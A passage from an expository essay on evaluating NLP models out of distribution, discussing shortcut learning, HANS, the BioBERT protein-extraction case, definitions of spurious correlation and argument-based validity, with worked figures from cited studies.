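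Large language models were another kind of exception to the pattern. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with a few Amazon reviews as examples in its prompt, scored 84.6% on Amazon, 6.3 points below the small fine-tuned model. On DynaSent it scored 74.9%, 27.5 points above it. Someone choosing between the two models by their Amazon scores would therefore have picked the worse one for DynaSent. Yuan and colleagues warn that DynaSent may not have been out of distribution for a model trained on so much public text.

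### What an average can hide

By then other researchers had begun to question accuracy on the line in general. Teney, Lin and colleagues found that models that perform better in distribution sometimes perform worse out of distribution (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). According to Salaudeen and colleagues, Teney's team found these exceptions by studying a more varied selection of models.

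Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified wrong labels in the training data as one possible cause. They trained more than 400 image classifiers on satellite photographs in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised the whole training set, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had memorised everything. A model can memorise a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the example, and those details may differ in new data. Text datasets contain wrong labels too, though seldom so many.

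Salaudeen and colleagues showed that the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can be positive across a whole test set but negative on a large part of it. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on familiar comments. On half of the new comments, A scores 90% and B scores 70%. On the other half, A scores 60% and B scores 70%. A's overall score on the new comments is 75% and B's is 70%, so A is more accurate on both familiar and new comments, although it is worse on half of the new ones.

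They looked for such cases with a search procedure. For each OOD example j, let s_j be 1 if the example is selected and 0 if it is not. The procedure looks for the selection of a given size that makes

corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD^s)

as low as possible, where acc_OOD^s is each model's accuracy on the selected examples and the correlation runs across models. In CivilComments, a version of the Civil Comments data, the OOD comments differ in the social groups they mention. With 710 models, the search found 25,000 of the 52,823 comments on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

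A search for reversals could find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Randomly chosen examples kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. It is less clear what the selected comments have in common. The best evidence that such a selection can correspond to a recognisable group comes from chest X-rays, where patients with certain conditions were more common in the selected part.

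### Agreement after allowing for in-domain accuracy

The same models may do well on two OOD test sets only because they are better at everything. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried to remove this effect. They fine-tuned four OPT models and three OLMo2 models, all open language models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested on the other dataset and six more NLI datasets. They removed neutral examples because datasets use that label differently, which left two labels and a chance accuracy of 50%.

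Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. A model that has barely started to learn will do badly on every test set, and will probably do better on all of them later. A simple correlation between scores on two test sets would mostly reflect this shared improvement, so they used partial correlation, which has three steps.

First, for each OOD dataset d, they fitted a curve f^d that predicts the model's OOD score from its in-domain score at the same point in training. They then subtracted the prediction from the actual score at each point t:

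e_t^d = s_t^(ood:d) − f^d(s_t^ind)

The remainder e is positive when the model does better on d than its in-domain score would suggest. Finally, they correlated the remainders for two datasets:

ρ^(d1,d2) = corr(e^d1, e^d2)

Suppose that at one point the curves predict 55% on HANS and 60% on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with rearranged words, and the model scores 58% and 57%. The remainders are +3 and −3. If higher scores than predicted on HANS kept coinciding with lower scores than predicted on PAWS, ρ would be negative.

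Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. Results on the same two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models and did not depend much on whether the model was trained on SNLI or MNLI. Replacing the fitted curves with straight lines made little difference.

The plain accuracy scores are easier to interpret. The table shows these scores for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

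| Test set | OPT 30B (%) | OLMo2 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B did well on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS. OPT and OLMo2 score almost the same on RTE, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS. Both leads are several times larger than the variation between runs. Depending on the test set, a researcher who used only one could have concluded that OPT generalises better, that OLMo2 does, or that they generalise about equally well.

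The partial correlations support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. They concern fluctuations during a model's training, after removing what in-domain accuracy predicts. Someone choosing between finished models has no reason to ignore in-domain accuracy. When a model is guessing on a dataset, its accuracy there also varies mostly at random, which may explain some of the unstable correlations involving OPT and PAWS.

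The study is also limited to NLI. Both model families are far behind the best models of late 2026, so failures such as OPT's on PAWS may not recur in newer ones. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether the test sets had been in the models' pretraining data. The results were mostly inconclusive, though they suggested that the models had not simply memorised the tests.

### Do OOD scores reveal known shortcuts?

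OOD tests that give conflicting results could still be useful if some of them reliably expose faulty models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, using ten question-answering models fine-tuned only on SQuAD. Five were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the researchers trained the other five.

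They ranked the models by accuracy on five OOD datasets from earlier studies, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the passage when the question begins with "Who". To measure reliance on a shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and calculated how much lower a model's accuracy was on the second group.

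The middle column below gives Kendall's τ between the models' ranking by score on each dataset and their ranking by average reliance on shortcuts. A high value means that models with better scores relied less on shortcuts. For the last column, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its average reliance on shortcuts, again with SQuAD questions.

| Dataset | τ when used as a test | Fall in accuracy when used for training (%) |
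|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which leaves the order unchanged.)

Ten models form 45 pairs. TriviaQA scores put about 90% of these pairs in the same order as the shortcut ranking, while NaturalQuestions scores did so for about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Ordinary SQuAD scores agreed with the shortcut ranking far more often than NaturalQuestions or SearchQA scores did. With so few models, however, TriviaQA's advantage over SQuAD is only two or three pairs, which is weak evidence that the best OOD tests match the shortcut ranking better than an in-domain test does.

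Which of two models scores higher can depend on the dataset. An ELECTRA model and a DeBERTa model both answered 89.25% of SQuAD questions correctly, and both scored about 48% on TriviaQA. On SearchQA, ELECTRA scored 35.9% and DeBERTa 19.1%, but on AdversarialQA, DeBERTa scored 41.9% and ELECTRA 37.9%.

Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions mainly test whether a model can handle their unusual formats, such as the markers between sections of a passage. They also think that datasets share shortcuts, because models trained on the OOD datasets relied on the same shortcuts as models trained on SQuAD. If so, a model could score well on the OOD datasets by using a shortcut it learned from SQuAD. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Think Twice* (2024). They found that some methods for removing shortcuts raised OOD scores, but that reduced reliance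 on the shortcuts could not explain the gains.

Using more datasets did not solve the problem. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), by Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, covers 15 OOD datasets. Štefánik and colleagues question whether using so many gives a better measure of robustness. In their own study, ranking the models by average score gave a τ of 0.76, lower than the τ for TriviaQA alone, although their published averages also include SQuAD.

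Because τ is low, a good score on NaturalQuestions is not a reliable sign that a model is free of the five shortcuts. The dataset can still be useful. Its questions come from people's web searches, so a company that answers such questions may care more about that score than about the shortcuts. The shortcuts are also only the faults that researchers already know about.

### How many test sets are enough?

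One OOD score supports a conclusion about one source of text, so a company that handles only Yelp reviews needs only a random sample of them as its test set. A single bad score can also refute a general claim. The fine-tuned OPT 30B's result on PAWS is enough to reject the claim that it can do NLI on any kind of text, but its 86.0% on MNLI could not have established that claim.

None of these studies gives a number of test sets that would justify a general claim, but a simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose researchers draw k sources at random from a declared population of sources, having decided in advance what score counts as a success. If the model would fail on a share q of all the sources, it succeeds on all k with probability (1 − q)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of failures that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

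q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Test sets passed | Share of sources on which the model could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Real test sets are rarely a random sample, and a test set similar to one already used adds little evidence. Some test sets, like those in BOSS, are chosen for their difficulty. Success on these is more impressive than the table implies, but failure is weaker evidence of how a model will perform on ordinary text.

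Five or ten test sets would be a modest start for a claim about a broad population. Researchers should choose them before seeing any scores, and the sets should differ in where the texts came from and in how people wrote and labelled the examples. Challenge sets for suspected shortcuts are worth adding, but they test whether a model relies on those shortcuts, so they shouldn't count towards the total.

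Reporting every score separately also helps. Averaged over the seven OOD test sets, OLMo2 32B beats OPT 30B by 70.2% to 63.9%, but OPT scores higher on SciTail, so a company whose texts resembled SciTail's science questions would have been better off with OPT.

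## When does a failure on new data come from poor internal validity?

A question-answering model that picks the first name in a passage whenever a question begins with "Who" is faulty even if it does well on its own test set. If it fails on another dataset, the new data may only have exposed the fault. Elangovan and colleagues think researchers often overlook this possibility. They write that OOD has become the most common explanation when a model does badly outside its official test set. The explanation is hard to refute, because almost any text counts as OOD under a broad enough definition. It also distracts from things developers control, such as how they prepared the training data.

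They argue that researchers should examine external validity only after establishing internal validity, and they propose six checks:

- how many spurious correlations and wrong labels the data contain
- whether the training data are varied and plentiful enough
- whether the training method can withstand flaws in the data
- whether tools for explaining models reveal a reliance on shortcuts
- whether the experiment is well designed and reproducible
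- whether the test set can expose what a model has failed to learn

Elangovan and colleagues admit that the checks on data, training and explanation are hard to carry out accurately. Nobody can rule out every shortcut, so a researcher who waited for proof of internal validity would never test a model on new text. Testing on new text is also one of the main ways to discover shortcuts. The rule is more useful as a warning against making claims about a wider population before looking for faults in the original result.

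### A program that reads about proteins

Their main evidence comes from software that extracts facts from biology papers. Cells control many proteins by attaching a phosphate group to them, a process called phosphorylation. In *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction*, Elangovan, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BioBERT, a language model pretrained on abstracts from the biomedical research database PubMed, to find pairs of proteins linked by phosphorylation. The model is given an abstract in which markers replace the two proteins' names, and predicts whether the abstract describes phosphorylation between them.

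The labels came from an existing database. A protein pair was labelled positive if the database listed it for that paper, and negative if the abstract mentioned both proteins but the database did not list them as a pair. Some labels were therefore wrong.

The test set had 352 pairs, 44 of them positive. The model labelled 24 pairs positive, and 15 of those labels were correct, a precision of 62.5%. The team then ran ten copies of the model on 18 million abstracts and kept the predictions with high confidence and close agreement across the copies. They checked 30 of the phosphorylation predictions by hand, and only 6 were correct.

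In 19 of the 24 errors, the abstract did not describe the relationship the model reported. For example, one abstract says that a mutation causes constant phosphorylation of the protein FLT3 and mentions another protein, IL3, in a different context, but the model reported phosphorylation between the two. Three other errors came from separate software that misidentified the proteins, and in the last two, the abstract never mentioned phosphorylation.

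The model made its confident predictions on abstracts whose vocabulary closely resembled that of the training abstracts, so unfamiliar words were not an obvious cause. The team concluded that the model could find relevant abstracts but had learned only shallow clues about which proteins were related.

### What did the surrogate models show?

In their later paper, Elangovan and colleagues tried to identify these clues by training simple "surrogate" models to imitate BioBERT. One surrogate used only common words. The other added a small decision tree with measures such as how often each protein's name appeared, how many sentences mentioned both proteins, and how close the names were to each other and to a trigger word such as "phosphorylates". None of these measures requires understanding what a sentence says about the proteins. They argue that if such a surrogate can reproduce BioBERT's predictions,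 there is no evidence that BioBERT learned anything more.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The correction matters here because 308 of the 352 test pairs were negative. A surrogate that always answered "no" would agree with the labels 87.5% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

| What the surrogate imitated | Kappa, words only | Kappa, with the added measures |
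|---|---|---|
| True labels, training set | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| True labels, test set | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| BioBERT's verdicts, test set | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| BioBERT's confident verdicts, new abstracts | 0.77 | 0.85 |

On the test set, the fuller surrogate matched BioBERT (0.73) better than it matched the true labels (0.55). This suggests that BioBERT relied on distance and similar clues more than it should have. But Elangovan and colleagues chose the measures after studying BioBERT's predictions on this task, which made the surrogate more likely to match BioBERT. Labelling errors would also lower the surrogate's agreement with the supposedly true labels. When the team checked the confident test predictions by hand, three that were false positives according to the dataset's labels were actually correct.

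The 0.85 on new abstracts is weaker evidence than it looks, because words alone gave 0.77. In the test set, a positive and a negative pair can come from the same abstract and share nearly all their words, so vocabulary is little help in predicting the label. Across all of PubMed, words such as "kinase" probably separate many of the abstracts. Elangovan and colleagues also took these verdicts from the most confident quarter, which left out borderline cases that would be harder to imitate. They chose confident verdicts because models tend to be less confident on OOD text. But the tests of OOD detectors showed that a classifier can remain confident when the topic or genre changes, so choosing confident verdicts does not rule out a shift.

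The results on two other datasets were weaker. On ChemProt, a dataset of protein-chemical relations, the fuller surrogate's kappa was 0.51 with BioBERT's test predictions and 0.48 with the true labels. The added measures made almost no difference. On SNLI, a surrogate that used clues such as sentence length and negation had a kappa of 0.34 with BERT's predictions and 0.33 with the true labels.

Elangovan and colleagues warn that low agreement does not rule out shortcuts, because a model might rely on thousands of rarer patterns that a simple surrogate cannot capture. Their method can suggest that a shortcut caused a high score, but they say that proving it would take further tests.

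Newer methods depend less on researchers guessing the right clues. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns that are common but unnecessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a rule that a computer can check, and then another model edits texts to test the pattern's effect. Methods that look inside a model are less reliable so far. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders can help when a spurious feature is simple but often find nothing on OOD data.

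### Could rarer positives explain the drop?

Prior shift, here a change in the proportion of positive pairs, could also explain BioBERT's low precision. In the test set, 12.5% of pairs were positive, and the negative pairs came only from abstracts that the database had already linked to protein interactions. Positive pairs are probably much rarer in PubMed as a whole. If so, precision would fall even if the model recognised each kind of pair as well as before.

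In the test set, the model found 15 of 44 positive pairs (34.1%) and raised 9 false alarms among 308 negative ones (2.9%). Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of new pairs are positive. Among 10,000 pairs, the model would find 68 of the 200 positive ones and raise 286 false alarms among the other 9,800. Its precision would be

68 / (68 + 286) = 19%

This is almost exactly the 20% the team found by hand. Correcting the three wrong labels would raise the predicted figure to about 28%. The 2% share of positives is an assumption, because nobody has measured the true share.

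The calculation also covers all the model's verdicts, whereas the 30 that the team checked were among its most confident. Its confident verdicts on the test set were all correct, so the fairer comparison is between 100% and 20%. This is only weak evidence against prior shift, because the 2022 paper lists just nine confident test verdicts. Having no false alarms among about 300 negatives is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. At that rate, and if confident verdicts covered a fifth of the positives, roughly as in the test set, 10,000 new pairs would yield 40 correct verdicts and 98 false alarms, a precision of 29%. Six correct out of 30 is compatible with a true precision of between about 10% and 37%, so prior shift could account for the drop, but only if the false-alarm rate were near the top of its plausible range.

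If prior shift was the cause, the test correctly measured how well BioBERT recognised each kind of pair, and only the precision failed to carry over. That would be an external validity problem. But both explanations could be partly right. A model that relies on distance will produce some false positives in any collection, and they will make up a larger share of its positive predictions where positive pairs are rare.

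### Scoring matched pairs

To detect shortcuts more directly, Elangovan and colleagues suggest adapting a method from clinical research, in which researchers match treated patients with similar untreated ones. Each sentence in a test set would have a slightly altered partner, and a model would get credit only if it classified both correctly. They give three simplified examples:

| Sentence | Altered partner | Correct answers | Matched-pair score |
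|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie is good" (model wrong) | "The movie is bad" (model right) | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| "The flower is pretty" (model right) | "The flowers are pretty" (model wrong) | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| "Tom did a great job" (model right) | "Jack did a great job" (model right) | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The model gets four of six sentences right (66.7%) with ordinary scoring, but one of three matched pairs right (33.3%) when scored by pair.

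Replacing "good" with "bad" in a sentence should change the label a model gives it, but replacing "Tom" with "Jack" should not. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the first a sensitivity test and the second an invariance test. A good test set needs both, because a model that gives every sentence the same label would pass all the invariance tests.

A model can score lower on matched pairs than on single sentences without using a shortcut. If it classifies 90% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it will get both sentences right in only 81% of pairs. A model that relies entirely on a shortcut can score below chance on pairs. Suppose a sentiment classifier uses only the marker "FROM-ORG-A", and researchers change "great" to "terrible" in each email but leave the marker alone. The classifier gives both versions the same label, so it gets exactly one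 of them right. It scores 50% on single emails and 0% on pairs, whereas random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

Researchers have applied a similar idea to language models' reasoning. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem in a mathematics benchmark and measures the relative fall in accuracy:

Δ% = (original accuracy − accuracy with irrelevant conditions) / original accuracy

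A model that fell from 80% to 60% would have a Δ%, or relative drop, of 25%. The paper treats a larger value as a sign that the model relies more on spurious features. But extra conditions also make a problem longer and could mislead a careful reader, so a model that solved the original properly might still fail on the altered version.

### Annotation artefacts

Some shortcuts in NLI datasets come from how crowd workers wrote the examples. To build SNLI, researchers showed workers a sentence and asked them to write one that was definitely true given the original (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, neutral sentences by adding a purpose ("to catch a stick")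 and entailed sentences by using a general word such as "animal". Some of these habits can be traced to the worked example in the instructions.

A simple classifier that saw only the workers' sentences, not the originals, labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into "easy" examples, which this classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

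Researchers can therefore find signs of a shortcut without a new source of text. The hard examples could also be more ambiguous, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap. Simply deleting the easy examples is not safe, because if researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a clue that a pair was not a contradiction.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict the labels of model-written sentences without seeing the originals. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' sentences contain similar patterns. A test set written by a second language model might not expose a shortcut that a classifier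 learned from the first model's sentences.

### Shared words in HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed HANS around three shortcuts that lead a model to predict too readily that one sentence follows from another. They also counted the MNLI training examples that supported or contradicted each shortcut. These counts overlap because the narrower shortcuts are special cases of the broader ones.

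| A model using the shortcut accepts any sentence that is | Mistake it would make | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the original | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| An unbroken run of words from the original | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the original | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

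McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The models were almost always right when a shortcut gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong answer, most of their scores were below 10%, though guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and did about equally well whether the shortcut gave the right or wrong answer, so they do not seem to have used the same shortcuts.

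McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples of the kinds found in HANS, which increased the training data by about 8%. After retraining, most of the models did very well on HANS. Because the models may have partly memorised the templates, the team also left some sentence types out of training and tested the models on those. BERT did well on some of the missing types but scored 0% on one involving passive sentences. It also improved on a separate dataset about comparisons, which suggests that it had learned more than the templates.

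Researchers still use HANS to look for shortcuts. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a new training method improved the HANS scores of LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI. Most of the gain came on pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

### Internal or external?

Elangovan and colleagues consider this kind of failure a problem of internal validity, because the model learned the wrong thing from its training data. Liao and colleagues consider it a problem of external validity, because BERT's MNLI score is a proper measurement on that dataset. The problem comes from treating progress on MNLI as progress on language inference in general.

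BERT's results on MNLI lend support to both views. It scored 84.1% on MNLI with the original training data and 84.4% after the extra training that greatly improved its HANS results, so the MNLI score couldn't show whether BERT was relying on shared words. Elangovan and colleagues (2022) cite a clearer case, in which researchers fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and some random starting values. Scores on the original test stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on pairs with a swapped subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A researcher who concluded from the original score that a model understood such sentences would often have been wrong, which supports the internal classification.

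On the other hand, only 261 sentence pairs in MNLI's training data contradict the shortcuts, which is less than 0.1% of the total. If such pairs are equally rare in the test set, a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than 0.1 points of accuracy. Its score would still accurately estimate its performance on other pairs written in the same way, as Liao and colleagues' view implies.

Neither classification is entirely clear. Elangovan and colleagues count spurious correlations as an internal validity problem and training samples that do not represent the target population as an external one, but the shortage of counterexamples in MNLI fits both descriptions. Gururangan and colleagues likewise call artefacts "a problem with the sample distribution", since every individual example can be correct.

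Liao and colleagues count label leakage as an internal problem, as when a dataset includes people's bank account numbers and the task is to predict whether they have an account. But they classify as external a case where models detected collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, which are used to treat the condition. In both cases the input contains a trace of the answer. The marker "FROM-ORG-A" is also a trace, though a less direct one, so even under their scheme one could argue that the email classifier's fault was internal.

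### Defining "spurious" without a second distribution

If a correlation is spurious only because it fails on other data, it is natural to class the problem as external. The problem can be internal only if researchers can identify the correlation as spurious within the original setting. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 papers use the term and found four main reasons for calling a correlation spurious, though a paper could give more than one.

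| Reason | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on unseen data | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% |
| Using it is socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
| A person doing the task would not use it | 18% |

Only 4% of the papers used a causal definition. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who appeal to unseen data rarely specify which data they mean. No correlation holds in every possible distribution, so without that information any correlation could count as spurious. Defining "spurious" as "fails on new data" is also circular, like defining OOD by a drop in performance, because a spurious correlation then cannot explain why a model failed on new data.

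Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares two formal definitions of a spurious feature, neither of which refers to a second distribution. The first, from earlier work by Gardner and colleagues, treats any single word as spurious if it helps to predict the label, because context can always change what a word contributes. The second is causal and treats a feature as spurious if it predicts the label but changing it would not change the correct label.

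Eisenstein illustrates the difference with reviews of pizza and sushi. Suppose the two foods are equally common in a dataset, and so are praise and criticism. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise:

p(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2

If α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment, so "pizza" is spurious on both definitions. "Delicious" also predicts a positive review, so it is spurious on Gardner and colleagues' definition. It is not spurious on the causal definition, because replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. The causal definition seems right here, since a sentiment classifier ought to use the word "delicious".

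Applying the causal definition requires knowing which changes should affect the answer, but it doesn't require a second dataset. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition is possible without such knowledge. For example, a person can say that which actors appear in a film should not affect whether a review of it is positive, even if films with certain actors usually get good reviews. Other data still help explain why the distinction matters. In a town that prefers sushi, α would be negative and a classifier that relied on "pizza" would often be wrong, but "delicious" would still be a compliment.

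Negation in NLI is harder to classify. A model can wrongly treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, yet removing "not" from a sentence often does change the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are more common in NLP than purely irrelevant ones. A model should interpret "not" together with the rest of both sentences, rather than ignore it as it should ignore an actor's name.

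So researchers can call a correlation spurious without naming a second distribution, provided they can say what the task requires. Most people would agree on what it requires when the cue is "FROM-ORG-A" or an actor's name. The distance between two proteins' names is a less clear case, because authors often mention two proteins close together when describing how one affects the other. Elangovan and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations from "reasonable heuristics", such as treating "good" as a sign of praise. They class distance as spurious because they consider it highly unreliable, but how unreliable a cue must be to count as spurious is partly a matter of judgement.

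### An experiment to separate the causes

Breaking down a fall in accuracy by type of shift would not show whether a shortcut caused it. Cai and colleagues' method separates the effect of changed inputs from that of changed labels. In HANS, the meaning of the sentences determines the label, so the method would attribute BERT's failure to the changed inputs whether BERT relied on shared words or was unfamiliar with the sentence structures. The search for badly affected subgroups in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* might show that the errors were concentrated in sentence pairs that share words, but not whether BERT already had the same weakness on MNLI.

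A better experiment would vary the source of the text and the suspected clue separately. Researchers would take random samples of familiar and new text. In each sample, they would edit some examples so that the clue pointed to the right label and others so that it pointed to the wrong one. People would then check that the edits had not changed the correct labels.

Suppose the clue agrees with the correct label in 95% of familiar text but only 50% of new text. The invented figures below, all in per cent, describe two models with the same overall scores.

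| Accuracy | Model that relies on a shortcut | Model unfamiliar with the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text, clue agrees with label | 90 | 88 |
| Familiar text, clue disagrees with label | 50 | 88 |
| New text, clue agrees with label | 90 | 70 |
| New text, clue disagrees with label | 50 | 70 |
| Familiar text overall | 88 | 88 |
| New text overall | 70 | 70 |

Both models fall from 88% to 70%, so an ordinary OOD test doesn't distinguish them, but the edited examples do. The shortcut model already does badly on familiar text when the clue is misleading, so its failure is one of internal validity in Elangovan and colleagues' sense. The other model doesn't use the clue and has trouble only with the new text, so its failure is one of external validity. A real model could easily have both problems.

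For BioBERT, researchers could add harmless words to the test abstracts to change the distance between protein names, and see whether the model's predictions changed. They would also need to label a random sample of new pairs, including those the model had rejected. If the model still found about 34% of the positives and wrongly flagged about 3% of the negatives, the fall in precision would come from prior shift. At the assumed rate of 2% positives, they would need to label about 2,200 pairs to find 44 positive ones.

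Such an experiment tests only the clues that researchers already suspect, and clumsy editing can itself make the text unfamiliar. With commercial models, researchers may also be unable to trace a shortcut to its source. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, but describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative. It could not confirm that either model was trained on the dataset containing the correlation. Editing the text could still show that a model depends on sentence structure, even if nobody outside the company can find out where it learned this.

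## Does the answer depend on what the score was meant to show?

Elangovan et al. and Liao et al. classify BERT's failure on HANS differently, partly because they base different claims on the same MNLI score. Many specialists in educational testing hold that validity is a property of such claims, not of the score itself.

### From a score to a claim

If a pupil gets 18 out of 20 in a test of adding fractions, the score is good evidence that they can add fractions, weaker evidence that they are good at mathematics, and almost no evidence that they would make a good engineer. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Samuel Messick later argued that validity also depends on the consequences of using a score. Michael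 Kane developed these ideas into a procedure called argument-based validity, in which researchers write down the conclusion they want to draw and the assumptions it depends on, then test those assumptions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this procedure to machine learning. They write

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the extra assumptions and I is the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Researchers define the conclusion, specify the conditions under which it follows, and gather evidence for and against those conditions. They then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports and check it again.

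Most conclusions need several steps, and each step has its own conditions.

| Step | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would get a similar score on new items from the same source | The test items are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do similarly on other benchmarks for the task | Performance is stable across datasets, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
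| Conceptualisation | It would do similarly on the task itself | The benchmark captures the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are varied, the data are plentiful, and the relevant features are included |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

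These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a weaker version may be enough for a particular claim.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case study is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known contest, models had to assign each picture to one of 1,000 classes, and the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. They ask whether this drop means that models got better at classifying images in general.

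Generalisation is well supported, even though researchers reused the same test data for years. Extrapolation is harder to defend. When another team rebuilt the dataset using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, probably because the team collected the pictures slightly differently. But the models' ranking stayed the same, and 16 models also ranked in almost the same order on other image collections.

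Conceptualisation has problems of its own. Each picture has a single official label, but about 20% of the pictures could reasonably have several, so the contest accepted an answer if one of its five guesses was the official label. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer" for a picture of one could get full credit even if its other four guesses were "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a reasonable guide to which of two models classifies images better, but a poor guide to how often either will be right.

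### One failure under three claims

Suppose an NLI model scores 90% on a benchmark and 20% on a challenge set similar to HANS, in which shared words always suggest the wrong answer. Its developer could make three claims about it:

- It scores 90% on this benchmark.
- It will score about 90% on our customers' text.
- It can judge entailment.

Salaudeen and colleagues work out what evidence a claim needs by first asking whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on a particular kind of message, while a construct is an abstract quality, such as reasoning, that they can measure only indirectly.

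The claim about the benchmark concerns a criterion the developer has already measured. People usually take it to mean that the model would also get about 90% on new pairs written in the same way. That reading depends on content validity (whether the test items cover what the claim is about) and on the conditions for generalisation. Evidence that the test pairs had leaked into the training data would count against the claim, but the 20% score on the challenge set doesn't, because that set comes from a different source.

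For the claim about customers' text, imagine an insurer that wants to know whether a message supports the statement "The customer wants to cancel". Accuracy on these messages is also a criterion, because the insurer could label a sample of them, but the developer has measured accuracy on something else. External validity is therefore at stake. The failure on the challenge set matters only if customers write similar sentences, such as "I would cancel if the price went up". Suppose the model gets 90% of ordinary messages right and 20% of these misleading ones. If 1% of messages are misleading, its accuracy is

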